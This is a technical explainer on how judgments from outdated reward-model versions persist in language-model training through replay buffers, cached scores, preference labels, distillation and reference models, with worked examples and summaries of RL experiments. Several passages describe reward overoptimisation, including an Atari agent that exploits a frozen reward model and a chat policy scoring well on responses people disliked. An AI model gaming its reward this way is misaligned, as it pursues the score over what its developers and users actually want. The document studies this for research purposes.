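# Training on judgments from outdated versions of a learned objective

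## How judgments are learned, stored and reused in training

Language models acquire much of their behaviour after pretraining, when developers train them on judgments. A judgment can be a score for one response, a label that marks the better of two, or the selection of one response out of many. People made most of these judgments in early systems, but a learned objective now makes many of them. This objective is usually a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human or AI judgments so that it can score any response. Sometimes it is a language model that grades responses against a written rubric. Developers revise the objective repeatedly while they train the policy, which is the model viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. Judgments from earlier versions of the objective, called stale judgments here, tend to stay in the training data. A policy that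 learns from old and new judgments together may therefore end up pursuing a blend of the old and new objectives. Residue is behaviour that a policy has because of an earlier objective version and would lack after training on the current version alone.

The arrangement goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips they preferred. While the policy produced behaviour, people compared clips of it and the software refitted the reward model to the comparisons gathered so far. A database stored each comparison as the two clips and the choice between them. Because the reward would shift while the policy was learning from it, the researchers chose policy-gradient methods, which work well under such changes.

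### From a pair of answers to a trained policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, two responses, and a label that says which is better. To turn such labels into scores, developers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a hidden score $r$ and makes the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depend on the gap between the scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

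If two responses have the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset probable, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on this kind of training, treats the probability formula as an approximation that often works well. The formula uses only the gaps between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a score of 2.0 has no meaning outside the reward model that produced it.

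The developer then trains the policy to earn high scores without straying far from a fixed reference model. The reference is usually the policy as it stood after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the stage in which it learned to imitate example responses. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's developers set $\beta$ at 0.01 for their smaller chat models and 0.005 for the larger ones. The best possible policy has a closed form:

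$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, a response that scores one point more than an equally likely rival ends up $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this solution backwards. If the reward fixes the best policy, the policy also fixes the reward: $r = \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, $Z(x)$ cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a loss on the policy alone:

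$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, using a reference model but no reward model. A label has the most effect when the policy's implied scores contradict it. A developer who revises the objective has no reward model to retrain, so they have to make the change through the labels.

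### Why the cycle repeats

These steps usually need repeating because the reward model learns from responses that an early policy wrote, and the policy's responses become less like those as training proceeds. The policy can then get high scores for responses that people would not prefer, which researchers call overoptimisation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a case from the development of a Meta chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which went through 15 versions. The reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. In the live test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team then kept the win rate below 65%.

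The usual remedy is another round of judging and training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the cycle as an algorithm. The latest policy produces two responses per prompt, and judges label the new pairs. The developer combines these with pairs from earlier rounds, trains a new reward model, decides whether to keep using the old reward models, picks a starting policy and trains it. Meta's developers collected comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches and trained five successive RLHF versions. A version of the objective can last for weeks, or for only a single batch in much faster set-ups. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), for example, updates alternate between the reward model and the policy, and the newly updated reward model ranks the next candidate responses.

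### Where a first judgment can survive

In an invented example, a user in round one asks how to back up a laptop, and the policy's response praises the question before giving four correct steps. Version 1 of the reward model scores the response at 2.0, the highest of eight samples. Before round two, the developer instructs annotators to mark flattery down, and version 2 scores the same response at 0.3. Version 3, used in round three, penalises both flattery and needless length. By then nobody would choose the response again, but its score of 2.0 may still affect training in several places.

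The most obvious is a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which the training software draws samples again. Each entry holds the prompt, the response, its reward and often the probability that the old policy gave each token (a word or piece of a word). *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) uses such a store to train a model again from the same starting point, replaying all the archived batches in their original order. Recomputing a judgment, which practitioners call relabeling, is easy because version 2 can score the stored text. But relabeling has to cover more than one entry. In one variant of the paper's experiments, the weight of a response is its reward minus the mean reward of all responses to the same prompt, divided by that mean, so a new score for one response changes the weights of the other responses to that prompt. Another variant trains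 the model to imitate every archived response, correct or incorrect, without using the rewards, so the laptop answer would keep its influence even after someone deleted its score of 2.0.

A cached score is a number stored under the response's identifier so that the response doesn't have to be scored again. Anyone with the text and the current reward model can compute a new score by running the model once. Tables that mix scores from different versions of the reward model are risky, because two versions can rank every response the same way and still produce scores that aren't comparable. Cached scores are also used to build preference pairs. The chapter on preference data in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how UltraFeedback, a public dataset, was made by pairing the highest-rated response to a prompt with a random lower-rated one. Correcting a rating doesn't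 change such a pair unless someone rebuilds it.

Selection discards more information. In rejection sampling, Nie and colleagues draw several responses per prompt and keep the top one if its score reaches a threshold. They add the prompt and that response to an SFT dataset, without the score or the losing responses. A developer can still score the laptop answer with version 2 and drop it, but would need separate logs or fresh samples to recover the plainer answer that version 1 ranked second. Nie and colleagues rebuild this dataset at every model update, but their SFT mixture also contains data from the post-training of Llama 3.1, which an earlier team had put together for a general assistant.

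For *Llama 2*, Meta trained each version up to the third only on answers from the preceding round. It found that the model had become worse at composing rhyming lines, so it began mixing in the best answers from all earlier rounds. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a model for images and text, likewise adds correct answers from each round's model to the next round's SFT data, and repeats this four times. An automatic correctness check stays valid longer than a style score. But the report also uses hand-written rules to filter out "overthinking", which a later version could well define differently.

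A preference pair stores the prompt, both responses and the label, sometimes with a grade of how much better the winner is. If an AI judge made the label, the developer can prompt the judge again under the new guideline. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimate in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that AI labelling costs less than a tenth as much as human labelling. Replacing human labels means paying people to label again, and Lambert counts a contract of about $500,000 among the smaller ones, so developers keep the labels they have. The Llama 2 reward models used 2.9 million comparisons. Meta's own annotators made 1.4 million of these, and the rest came from public datasets that other groups had gathered by their own criteria. Meta's developers saw no harm from the public data and kept it.

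Old reward models can also remain in use. Wolf and colleagues test setups that average the scores or the weights of all reward models trained so far, so the first version helps score responses that did not exist when it was the latest.

An older model's weights can preserve a judgment that was never recorded elsewhere. If the round-one policy learned to open with praise, a newer or smaller model trained on its outputs or probabilities (distillation) can learn to do the same. The smaller Llama 2 chat models learned from selected answers of the largest one. By Lambert's account, DeepSeek took more than 100,000 initial training examples for its reasoning model R1 from an earlier checkpoint and filtered them heavily. An older model's weights contain no label that the developer can recompute. The nearest substitute is to score the older model's outputs with the current version of the objective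 and keep only those that pass.

The value estimator is easier to overlook. Many reinforcement learning methods work with the advantage, the reward minus an expected reward. In the notation of *S2T-RLHF* (2026), this is roughly $A_t \approx R(y) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the estimate at that point in the response. If a network learned $V$ under version 1, it predicts a reward near 2.0 for prompts like the laptop one. A good plain answer that earns 1.0 from version 2 then has an advantage of about −1, and the update makes it less likely. In the simplest methods, this error averages out over many samples and only adds noise, because the same $V$ is subtracted whichever token comes next. In methods that use $V$ in place of part of the reward, the error can bias updates until the estimator adjusts to version 2. A developer can't relabel an estimator but can refit it to current rewards or restart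 it, for instance from the SFT model, which is where Lee and colleagues start theirs. GRPO, the method that Nie and colleagues settled on, avoids the problem by comparing each response with others to the same prompt, all under current scores.

The starting checkpoint and the reference model also store old judgments in their weights, where developers cannot read them. In the closed-form solution, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ multiplies the new reward term, so whatever version 1 made likely in the reference model stays likely unless the new reward outweighs it. Wolf and colleagues compare starting each round from the SFT model, the latest policy, or an interpolation between the last round's starting model and its result. They warn that starting from the latest policy is risky if training cannot undo undesirable behaviour from earlier rounds. Nie and colleagues use a moving average of the initial and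 intermediate checkpoints as their reference model. A developer can return to a checkpoint from before version 1, but must then repeat the training done since, and old judgments may remain in the data. Meta's developers began each Llama 2 RLHF version from the base model, but from version 4 onward the training data again included answers selected in earlier versions.

### Three uses of the word "stale"

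The score of 2.0 is stale in the sense that matters for residue, because version 1 of the objective gave it and version 2 would not. Much recent research instead uses "stale" to describe old responses. In *Probe the Harness* (2026), the software generates a batch and trains on it some number of updates later, while the reward remains a fixed rule about the last number in the response. With a delay of 32 updates, one method ended with an average reward of 0.002 or less and another with 0.73 to 0.86. Because the objective never changed, such results are about how a method handles off-policy data, meaning responses that an earlier or different policy produced. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the damage to a narrow class of updates that lower the probability of tokens the current policy has already made unlikely, and finds that old responses otherwise provide useful signal. An old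 response is off-policy data, but it carries no stale judgment if its score comes from the current version of the objective.

Lee and colleagues call a reward model stale when it no longer fits the responses of the current policy. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) explain the cause in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model scores a single response by implicit comparison with the responses in its training data, so its scores depend on which policy wrote those. A model that takes both responses as input and predicts the winner largely avoids this dependence. The other remedy is to retrain the reward model, which fixes the mismatch but makes every score from the previous version an old judgment. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), each round trains the reward model on comparisons between responses from the updated policy and the previous one. The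 policy did best when the reward model's data also included first-round pairs labeled by the original reward model.

### Why developers revise an objective

Whether an old judgment is wrong depends on why the reward model was revised. Often the old version made errors, and the revision brings the reward model closer to the same aim. In the simulations of Wolf and colleagues, for example, one large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges in all four rounds, so a label from round one is just as correct in round four. They expect a reward model that learns from all the pairs to come closer to the true preferences. The revision overturns only the scores that the old reward model got wrong.

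In the laptop case, the developer changed the aim, so the annotator who picked the response with the praise had correctly answered a question the developer no longer asks. Nie and colleagues changed the questions they asked annotators during the project in response to user feedback, new abilities such as image generation, and observed failures. They kept two questions throughout: whether a response refuses unnecessarily and whether it repeats a template. Old answers to those two questions keep their meaning, but old answers to the others may not.

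People's preferences can also change while the developer's aim of satisfying them stays the same. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's *RLHF Book*, lists drift during and after labelling among the known problems with preference data. There is little direct evidence of how large this drift is. If annotators disagree with last year's labels, a developer will also struggle to tell whether preferences drifted or the instructions or workforce changed.

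After aims or preferences change, old labels remain correct for pairs on which the old and new standards agree, but are wrong for the rest. More careful annotation at the time would not have prevented these errors, because it would have produced the same labels.

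## What theory predicts when training mixes old and new judgments

One prompt with two possible responses, A and B, is enough to work out most of how stale judgments affect a policy. In the laptop example, A is the answer that opens with praise and B is the plain one. Version 1 of the reward model scores A higher, and version 2 scores B higher. The policy gives A probability $p$ and B probability $1-p$. The calculations are easiest in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which convert to probabilities as score gaps do in the Bradley–Terry formula. Negative log-odds mean that B is more likely. At −1, for example, A has a probability of 27%.

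### Learning from stored scores

Suppose a store holds many copies of each response, some with a score from version 1 and some with a score from version 2. A network that learns to predict these scores, such as a value estimator, minimises the squared error $\sum_v w_v (f-r_v)^2$. Here $r_v$ is the score from version $v$, and $w_v$ is the share of that response's samples that carry it. The best prediction is the weighted average:

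$$\bar r(y) = \sum_v w_v(y)\, r_v(y)$$

Suppose version 1 of the objective scores response A at 1 and response B at 0, while version 2 scores A at 0 and B at 0.6. If a share $w$ of the scores for each response is old, A averages $w$ and B averages $0.6(1-w)$, so A has the higher average once $w$ exceeds 37.5%. This can happen when old scores are a minority because version 1 separates the responses by 1 point and version 2 separates them by only 0.6. If version 1's scores were three times as large, an old share of 17% would be enough.

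The share of old scores also differs between responses. As the policy learns to prefer B, it writes A less often, so A gets few new scores. If the store holds 100 old scores for each response and 300 new scores for B, B averages 0.45 and A stays at 1. A's average then comes entirely from version 1, although the developer revised the reward model to discourage A. A policy that learns from these averages moves back towards A, and if it learns only from the store, nothing corrects the error. If it keeps sampling, each new copy of A scores 0, and 123 of them bring A's average below B's, as long as B's average doesn't change.

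*Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this averaging in teams of simulated agents. A language model revises the agents' reward weights during training, and the replay buffer holds 5,000 episodes, so one training batch can mix rewards computed under different weights from across that span. The gradients then average over "mutually inconsistent objectives". The old rewards can't be relabeled because the buffer stores the final rewards but not the quantities used to compute them.

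Policy-gradient methods work from samples. They raise the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score, and the basic formula assumes that the current policy $\pi$ wrote the sample. If an older policy $\mu$ wrote it, the sample needs a weight, which is its probability now divided by its probability then:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\; r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

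If the old policy gave A 80% and the current one gives it 20%, each stored A is weighted by a quarter and each stored B by four. This correction, called importance weighting, adjusts for which policy wrote the response but doesn't change the score $r(y)$. If that score is stale, the formula gives an unbiased estimate of the old objective's gradient. If the scores come from several versions of the objective, it estimates the gradient of an average of those versions. When each sample is divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, each version is weighted by its share of the whole store. This removes the imbalance between A and B, but the result is still an average over versions.

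The correction is also hard to apply to long responses, because the ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy makes each of 500 tokens 2% more likely, the product is about 20,000. Training software therefore clips the ratios, which biases the update, as Zhang (2026) notes in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*. Zhang's alternative fits the logarithm of the ratio to the score by least squares, which removes the multiplier from the gradient. This method works with old responses, but its derivation assumes a single reward function, so a stored score from version 1 would enter the regression target uncorrected.

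### The KL penalty and the shape of the blend

With averaged scores, the best policy under the KL penalty is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\bar r/\beta)$, normalized as before. Write $\pi_v$ for the policy that version $v$ would produce alone, and suppose that the shares $w_v$ are the same for every response to the prompt. Then

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_v \pi_v(y)^{w_v}$$

This is a normalized geometric mixture. Each $\pi_v$ contains one factor of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and so does the product, because the shares add up to one. For two responses, the mixture's log-odds are the weighted average of the versions' log-odds. With $\beta=0.5$ and a reference model that gives each response a probability of 50%, version 1 alone would give A a probability of 88%, and version 2 alone would give it 23%. Half old and half new scores give it 60%.

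Zhang proves that this kind of optimum is unique, and that any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the optimum. A policy trained to convergence on mixed scores is therefore exactly the policy that a single reward model with averaged scores would have produced, rather than one that switches between two objectives.

Suppose there is a third response, C. Version 1 alone would give A 89%, C 10% and B 1%, and version 2 alone would swap the figures for A and B. A policy that followed each version half the time would still choose C 10% of the time. The geometric mixture with equal shares gives C 35% and A and B 33% each, because A and B each have a very low probability under one version, while C has a moderate probability under both. Residue can therefore appear as behaviour that neither version alone would often produce.

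For multi-step tasks, *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same exponential form at each step, with the best achievable future value in place of the score. Some methods instead improve each token separately, using the old policy's advantages. Zhang shows that the product of these per-token targets equals the whole-response optimum only under a special condition, so the geometric formula is an approximation for those methods.

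Old responses can affect the trained policy even when every score is current, if the method uses the policy that generated each response as its reference model, as Zhang's does. Suppose version 2 scores A and B equally. The target probability of A is then 80% for samples from an old policy that gave A 80%, and 50% for samples from a policy that gave it 50%. Zhang shows that even with unlimited capacity, a policy fitted to both sets of samples reaches a compromise that depends on how much data each policy supplied.

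### When the reference model moves

Many procedures train in rounds, and some use the policy from the last round as the reference model for the next. The first round then gives $\pi_1\propto\pi_0\exp(r_1/\beta)$. The second multiplies $\pi_1$ by $\exp(r_2/\beta)$, and after $K$ rounds

$$\pi_K(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(y)\Big)$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, the start is 50/50, and A is ahead by 2 points in round one and behind by 1 in round two. A's log-odds go from 0 to 2 to 1, so A ends at 73%. If round two had started from $\pi_0$ instead, A would have ended at 27%.

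Round one's contribution never shrinks, and later rounds can only offset it by adding contributions of the opposite sign. A second round, under version 2, brings A back to 50%, and a third brings it to 27%. After ten rounds in total, A falls to 0.03%, far lower than version 2 would put it in a fresh run. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give this accumulation as a reason to keep the original model as the reference throughout. The penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but the reward estimates come to dominate the final policy. If the reward doesn't change, $K$ rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of $\beta/K$.

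The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes ProRL, a method that periodically resets the reference model to a recent snapshot of the policy. Without these resets, the penalty for diverging from the reference grows and stalls training after a few hundred steps. If the reward changes before a reset, the snapshot still reflects training on the old reward.

The reference model is easy to confuse with the starting weights, since developers often use the same checkpoint for both. The reference appears in the formula for the optimum and the starting weights do not. They matter only if training stops early. In the two-round example, round two gives A these probabilities:

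| Reference model in round two | Starting weights | Trained to the optimum | Stopped halfway (in log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 27% | 38% |
| Original model | Round-one policy | 27% | 62% |
| Round-one policy | Original model | 73% | 62% |
| Round-one policy | Round-one policy | 73% | 82% |

In practice, training usually stops before reaching the optimum, so a comparison of starting checkpoints like that of Wolf and colleagues measures both what the objective favours and how far from the optimum training stopped.

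Mathematicians call the step from $\pi_{k-1}$ to $\pi_k$ mirror descent, and research on it covers both the accumulation and its drawbacks. *Leverage the Average* (Vieillard, Kozuno et al., 2020) shows that a KL penalty in approximate value iteration implicitly averages the estimates of how much reward will follow each action, and derives a strong performance guarantee from this. Averaging helps when all the estimates concern one reward function, because their errors partly cancel. After the developer revises the reward function, however, the average still includes estimates based on the old one.

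Whether that counts as a failure depends on how regret is measured. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes static regret, which compares a learner with the best single policy for all rounds, from dynamic regret, which compares it with the best policy for each round. A learner that always chose A in the two-round example would have no static regret, because A is one point ahead in total. Its dynamic regret would be one point, all from round two. A developer who has changed the aim cares about dynamic regret. The paper's algorithm takes mirror-descent steps and resets its policy estimate at fixed intervals, which discards what the policy learned from old rewards along with everything else it had learned. The algorithm's guarantee needs a bound on how much the best policy changes over time. It also assumes that the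 learner receives the whole reward function after each episode, including the reward for actions it didn't take.

### Pooled preference labels

Preference labels average differently from scores, because a label doesn't record how much better the winner was. Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons of A with B. The old labels make up 60% and all favour A, and the new ones make up 40% and all favour B. The Bradley–Terry formula fits a single gap between the scores, and the best fit makes the predicted probability equal to the observed share:

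$$\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.6 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}=\ln 1.5\approx 0.41$$

If 60% of the labels come from version 1, which always picks A, and 40% from version 2, which always picks B, the fitted model scores A higher by 0.41, however narrowly version 1 preferred A and however strongly version 2 prefers B. If the labels are noisy, the fit averages each version's probability of choosing A, not the gap between its scores for A and B. With the same split and true gaps of 2 for version 1 and −1 for version 2, the fitted gap is 0.56, while averaging the gaps would give 0.8.

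DPO can turn a modest majority in the labels into a strong preference in the policy. The fitted reward gap between two responses equals $\beta$ times the change in the policy's log-odds relative to the reference model. If the labels favor A over B by 60 to 40, the reference model is split 50/50, and $\beta=0.1$, the policy's odds for A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so it picks A 98% of the time. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) used this value of $\beta$ in its language-model experiments.

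Son and colleagues observe that standard DPO treats a change in preferences as label noise. Its loss function does give every label equal weight, but random errors and stale labels have different effects as the data grow. If annotators make random errors less than half the time, more labels make the correct answer clearer. Stale labels all err in the same direction on the pairs where the versions disagree, so a larger dataset with the same 60/40 split only makes the wrong ranking more certain. Son and colleagues address this by giving older labels less weight, and they provide an error bound for the method. Xiong and colleagues fit their reward model to all the comparisons gathered so far, which is right for their analysis because they assume one true reward that never changes.

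### Imitating an older model

Supervised fine-tuning maximises the average log-probability of the example responses. If an older model wrote the examples, the student does best by matching that model's probabilities. If round one raised the older model's probability of choosing A from 50% to 88%, the student also learns to choose A 88% of the time. By the relation behind DPO, with $\beta=1$, the student's log-odds of 2 reproduce version 1's two-point gap, even though the data contain no scores or labels. If the developer then trains the student under version 2, with the student itself as the reference model, A ends at 73%, just as if the student had gone through round one.

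Selecting samples by version 1's scores strengthens the preference the student copies. If the policy produces A half the time, keeping the better of two samples yields A 75% of the time, and keeping the best of eight yields A 99.6% of the time. The student trains only on the selected samples, so choosing from a larger set teaches it a stronger preference for A.

When half the examples come from an old model and half from a new one, the student learns the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. In the case with a third response, C stays at 10%, whereas mixed scores would have raised it to 35%. The student writes A and B about equally often. Stored scores and imitation data may therefore affect behavior differently. With scores, the policy compromises between the two objectives on each prompt, while with imitation it sometimes acts on one and sometimes on the other.

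### When residue should vanish

Suppose the current policy writes all the training responses, version 2 scores all of them, and the reference model predates version 1. The optimum then depends only on version 2 and the reference model. If the policy also tries every relevant response often enough and trains for long enough, it should reach that optimum whether or not it ever trained on version 1.

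Enough exploration may be the hardest of these conditions to meet, because a strong old habit prevents the policy from writing the responses that would correct it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive how probabilities move when a policy follows the gradient of expected reward:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j$$

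Here $a_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, its score minus the current average. With only A and B, the right-hand side becomes $2p(1-p)(r_A-r_B)$. When A has a probability of 99.9%, the log-odds change 250 times more slowly than at 50%, even with exact gradients. When gradients are estimated from samples, a group of eight responses contains a B only 0.8% of the time. In the other groups all the scores are equal, so GRPO assigns every response an advantage of zero.

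Methods that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover all prompts and responses, which is infeasible because the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. Xiong and colleagues address this with an online algorithm in which a second policy generates the responses whose reward estimates are most uncertain relative to the main policy. They omit this step when the existing data already provide enough coverage.

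### When the new objective is indifferent

Even with fresh samples and current scores, the effects of version 1 can persist wherever version 2 scores responses equally. Suppose version 1 scored numbered lists higher, and version 2 gives a list (A) and a paragraph (B) the same score. If those are the only two responses, both advantages are zero and the policy keeps whatever preference for lists it learned from version 1. In a store of mixed scores, the 37.5% threshold falls to zero, because any share of old scores is enough to favor A. In pooled labels, if 60% are old and all favor A, and 40% are new and split evenly, A gets 80% of the wins and a gap of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4. Such ties are common. For example, an automatic check of a final answer gives every correct response the same score, whatever its style.

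When worse responses are also present, reward maximisation makes the habit stronger. Sinha and colleagues say that the likelier of two equally good responses receives the larger update. With only those two responses, this can't happen because neither has an advantage. Suppose A starts at 60%, B at 20% and a wrong answer, C, at 20%, with scores of 1, 1 and 0. A and B have the same advantage, but A's is multiplied by a probability three times as large. Solving Sinha and colleagues' equations for this case shows that by the time C has fallen to 2%, A has risen to 87% and B has dropped to 11%, even though B earned the highest possible score throughout. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each score by the probability of the response, which would bring equally good responses to equal shares. They proposed this to increase variety, but it would also gradually remove a habit that the current objective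 doesn't reward.

A KL penalty can also remove the list habit, depending on the reference model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the general point that the optimal policy depends on the reward, the reference model, and the type and strength of the penalty. When two responses have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities is the same under the optimal policy as under the reference model. A reference model from before version 1 would therefore return the list habit to its earlier level, while one trained under version 1 would preserve it.

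The pull is weak at the usual settings. For two responses, a distance of 2 in log-odds from the reference has the same effect as a score gap of $2\beta$. With the $\beta$ of 0.01 used for the smaller Llama 2 models, that gap is 0.02 points, which small errors in the reward model could easily hide. The effect also depends on which part of the KL divergence is penalized. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) splits the divergence into one part for the division between good and bad responses and others for the mix within each group. Penalizing only the first part does not change the mix among the good responses, so it would leave the list habit unchanged even with a clean reference model.

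### Which assumptions fail in large networks

The formulas describe ideal optima under conditions that real training only partly meets. For example, Zhang's result on several sampler versions requires complete responses that have not been filtered by outcome. If developers keep only the highest-scoring samples, the proportions of stored responses no longer match what the old policies wrote. The analysis also requires every policy to give every possible response a nonzero probability. A common sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens sets some of those probabilities to zero, and reweighting cannot recover a response that never occurs.

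Another assumption is that some setting of the weights produces exactly the ideal policy. If none does, methods with the same target can end at different approximations of it. Zhang shows that maximising the penalised reward and fitting the log-ratio by least squares agree when the network can produce the ideal policy, but can disagree when it can't. How much an old judgment influences the network can then depend on the training method as well as the data.

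The two-response model's least realistic assumption is that each prompt can be treated separately. Xiong and colleagues instead assume a score that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, with the same weights for all prompts. If the only feature is whether the response opens with praise, and 1,000 old pairs across many prompts favour praise while 600 new pairs favour its absence, the fitted weight for praise is $\ln(1000/600)$, or 0.51. Because that weight applies to every prompt, a developer could replace every old label on the laptop question with new ones that oppose praise and still get a model that opens its answer with praise. New labels also affect other prompts, so 2,000 of them on other subjects would turn the weight negative and discourage praise on prompts where every label is old.

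## Experiments with stored experience and a changing reward

Video games and simulated robots are convenient for studying stale judgments because a researcher can store every step an agent takes, change the reward partway through training, and measure the result against a true score that the agent never sees. In theory, an agent that learns from this stored experience optimises an average of the old and new rewards. The first researchers to train deep networks on learned rewards expected this problem and designed their methods to avoid it, so their papers describe precautions more often than measurements.

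### Early precautions

Christiano and colleagues trained their agents on fresh experience, which left few old scores to reuse when the reward model changed. For the simulated robots, they also retuned the bonus for varied behaviour, because the usual setting might lead to too little exploration when the reward is changing. For the Atari games, they trained the reward model on the first comparisons for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the agent began to learn. This was meant to reduce the chance that the agent would irreversibly learn a bad policy from an untrained reward model.

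Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of expert play to the comparisons. To learn from both, they chose a method with a replay buffer, in which a value network learns to predict how much reward will follow each action. The buffer held the agent's last million steps, and the reward model changed every 100,000 steps, so stored rewards would have come from about ten versions of the model. To avoid this, they left rewards out of the buffer. Each entry recorded what the agent saw and did, and the current reward model scored it whenever training sampled it.

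An older reward model could still influence which steps the software sampled. The software sampled a step more often if the value network's prediction for it had a large error, and it updated the recorded error only when it sampled the step again. The value network also kept its weights when the reward changed.

One comparison by Ibarz and colleagues bears on how much this mattered. They froze the final reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. If hundreds of reward revisions had done much lasting harm to the original agent, the new one should have played better. It was not significantly better in any of the nine games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it was much worse, because it found behaviour that the frozen model rewarded too highly, and no new labels arrived to correct the model. This is evidence against substantial lasting harm, but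 the exploitation of the frozen model could hide a smaller benefit from training a new agent.

### Relabeling the whole buffer

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, kept the scores in the buffer and replaced all of them at every revision. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. The agent explores for 10,000 steps without a task. Its reward grows with the distance between its current state and the states it has already visited, and the buffer stores each step with this novelty reward.
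2. A teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the software adds the answers to a growing set of labels.
3. The software fits the reward model to these labels, using the Bradley–Terry formula on the total reward of each clip.
4. The new reward model rescores every step in the buffer, including those from the exploration stage.
5. The agent acts and stores new steps with current scores, while the value network and policy train on random samples from the whole buffer. After 20,000 steps on the walking and running tasks, the teacher answers more queries and the cycle repeats from step 2.

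The first rescoring replaces a reward for novelty with a reward for the task. Later rescorings correct errors in the reward model without changing what it is meant to measure.

Lee, Smith and Abbeel measured the effect of relabeling on Quadruped-walk, a task in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk. The teacher was a program that answered 1,400 queries, 70 at a time, according to the true task reward. Over ten runs per variant, relabeling significantly improved performance, and the exploration stage improved it further. The researchers show these gains as learning curves and do not quantify them. On three walking and running tasks, the full method with 1,400 queries matched an agent that had trained on the true reward from the start. Any lasting effect of earlier reward models on the policy and value network was therefore too small to show in the final score.

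*Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar test with scores that are wrong in a known direction. The method gives an agent examples of poor-quality behaviour and labels every step with a reward of zero. PEBBLE and three related algorithms would normally overwrite those zeros when they next revise the learned reward. When the researchers left the zeros in place, the agent did worse on a walking task, probably because the false zeros kept biasing it. This kind of error resembles a stale judgment more than random error does, because nothing in later training cancels it.

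The harm from not relabeling stored data should depend on how much the scores change between versions of the reward model. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) measures this change by scoring each stored step with successive reward models and computing the variance. When labels were scarce, adding a training objective based on consistency over time made the scores steadier, which leaves less to correct in any data that a developer fails to relabel.

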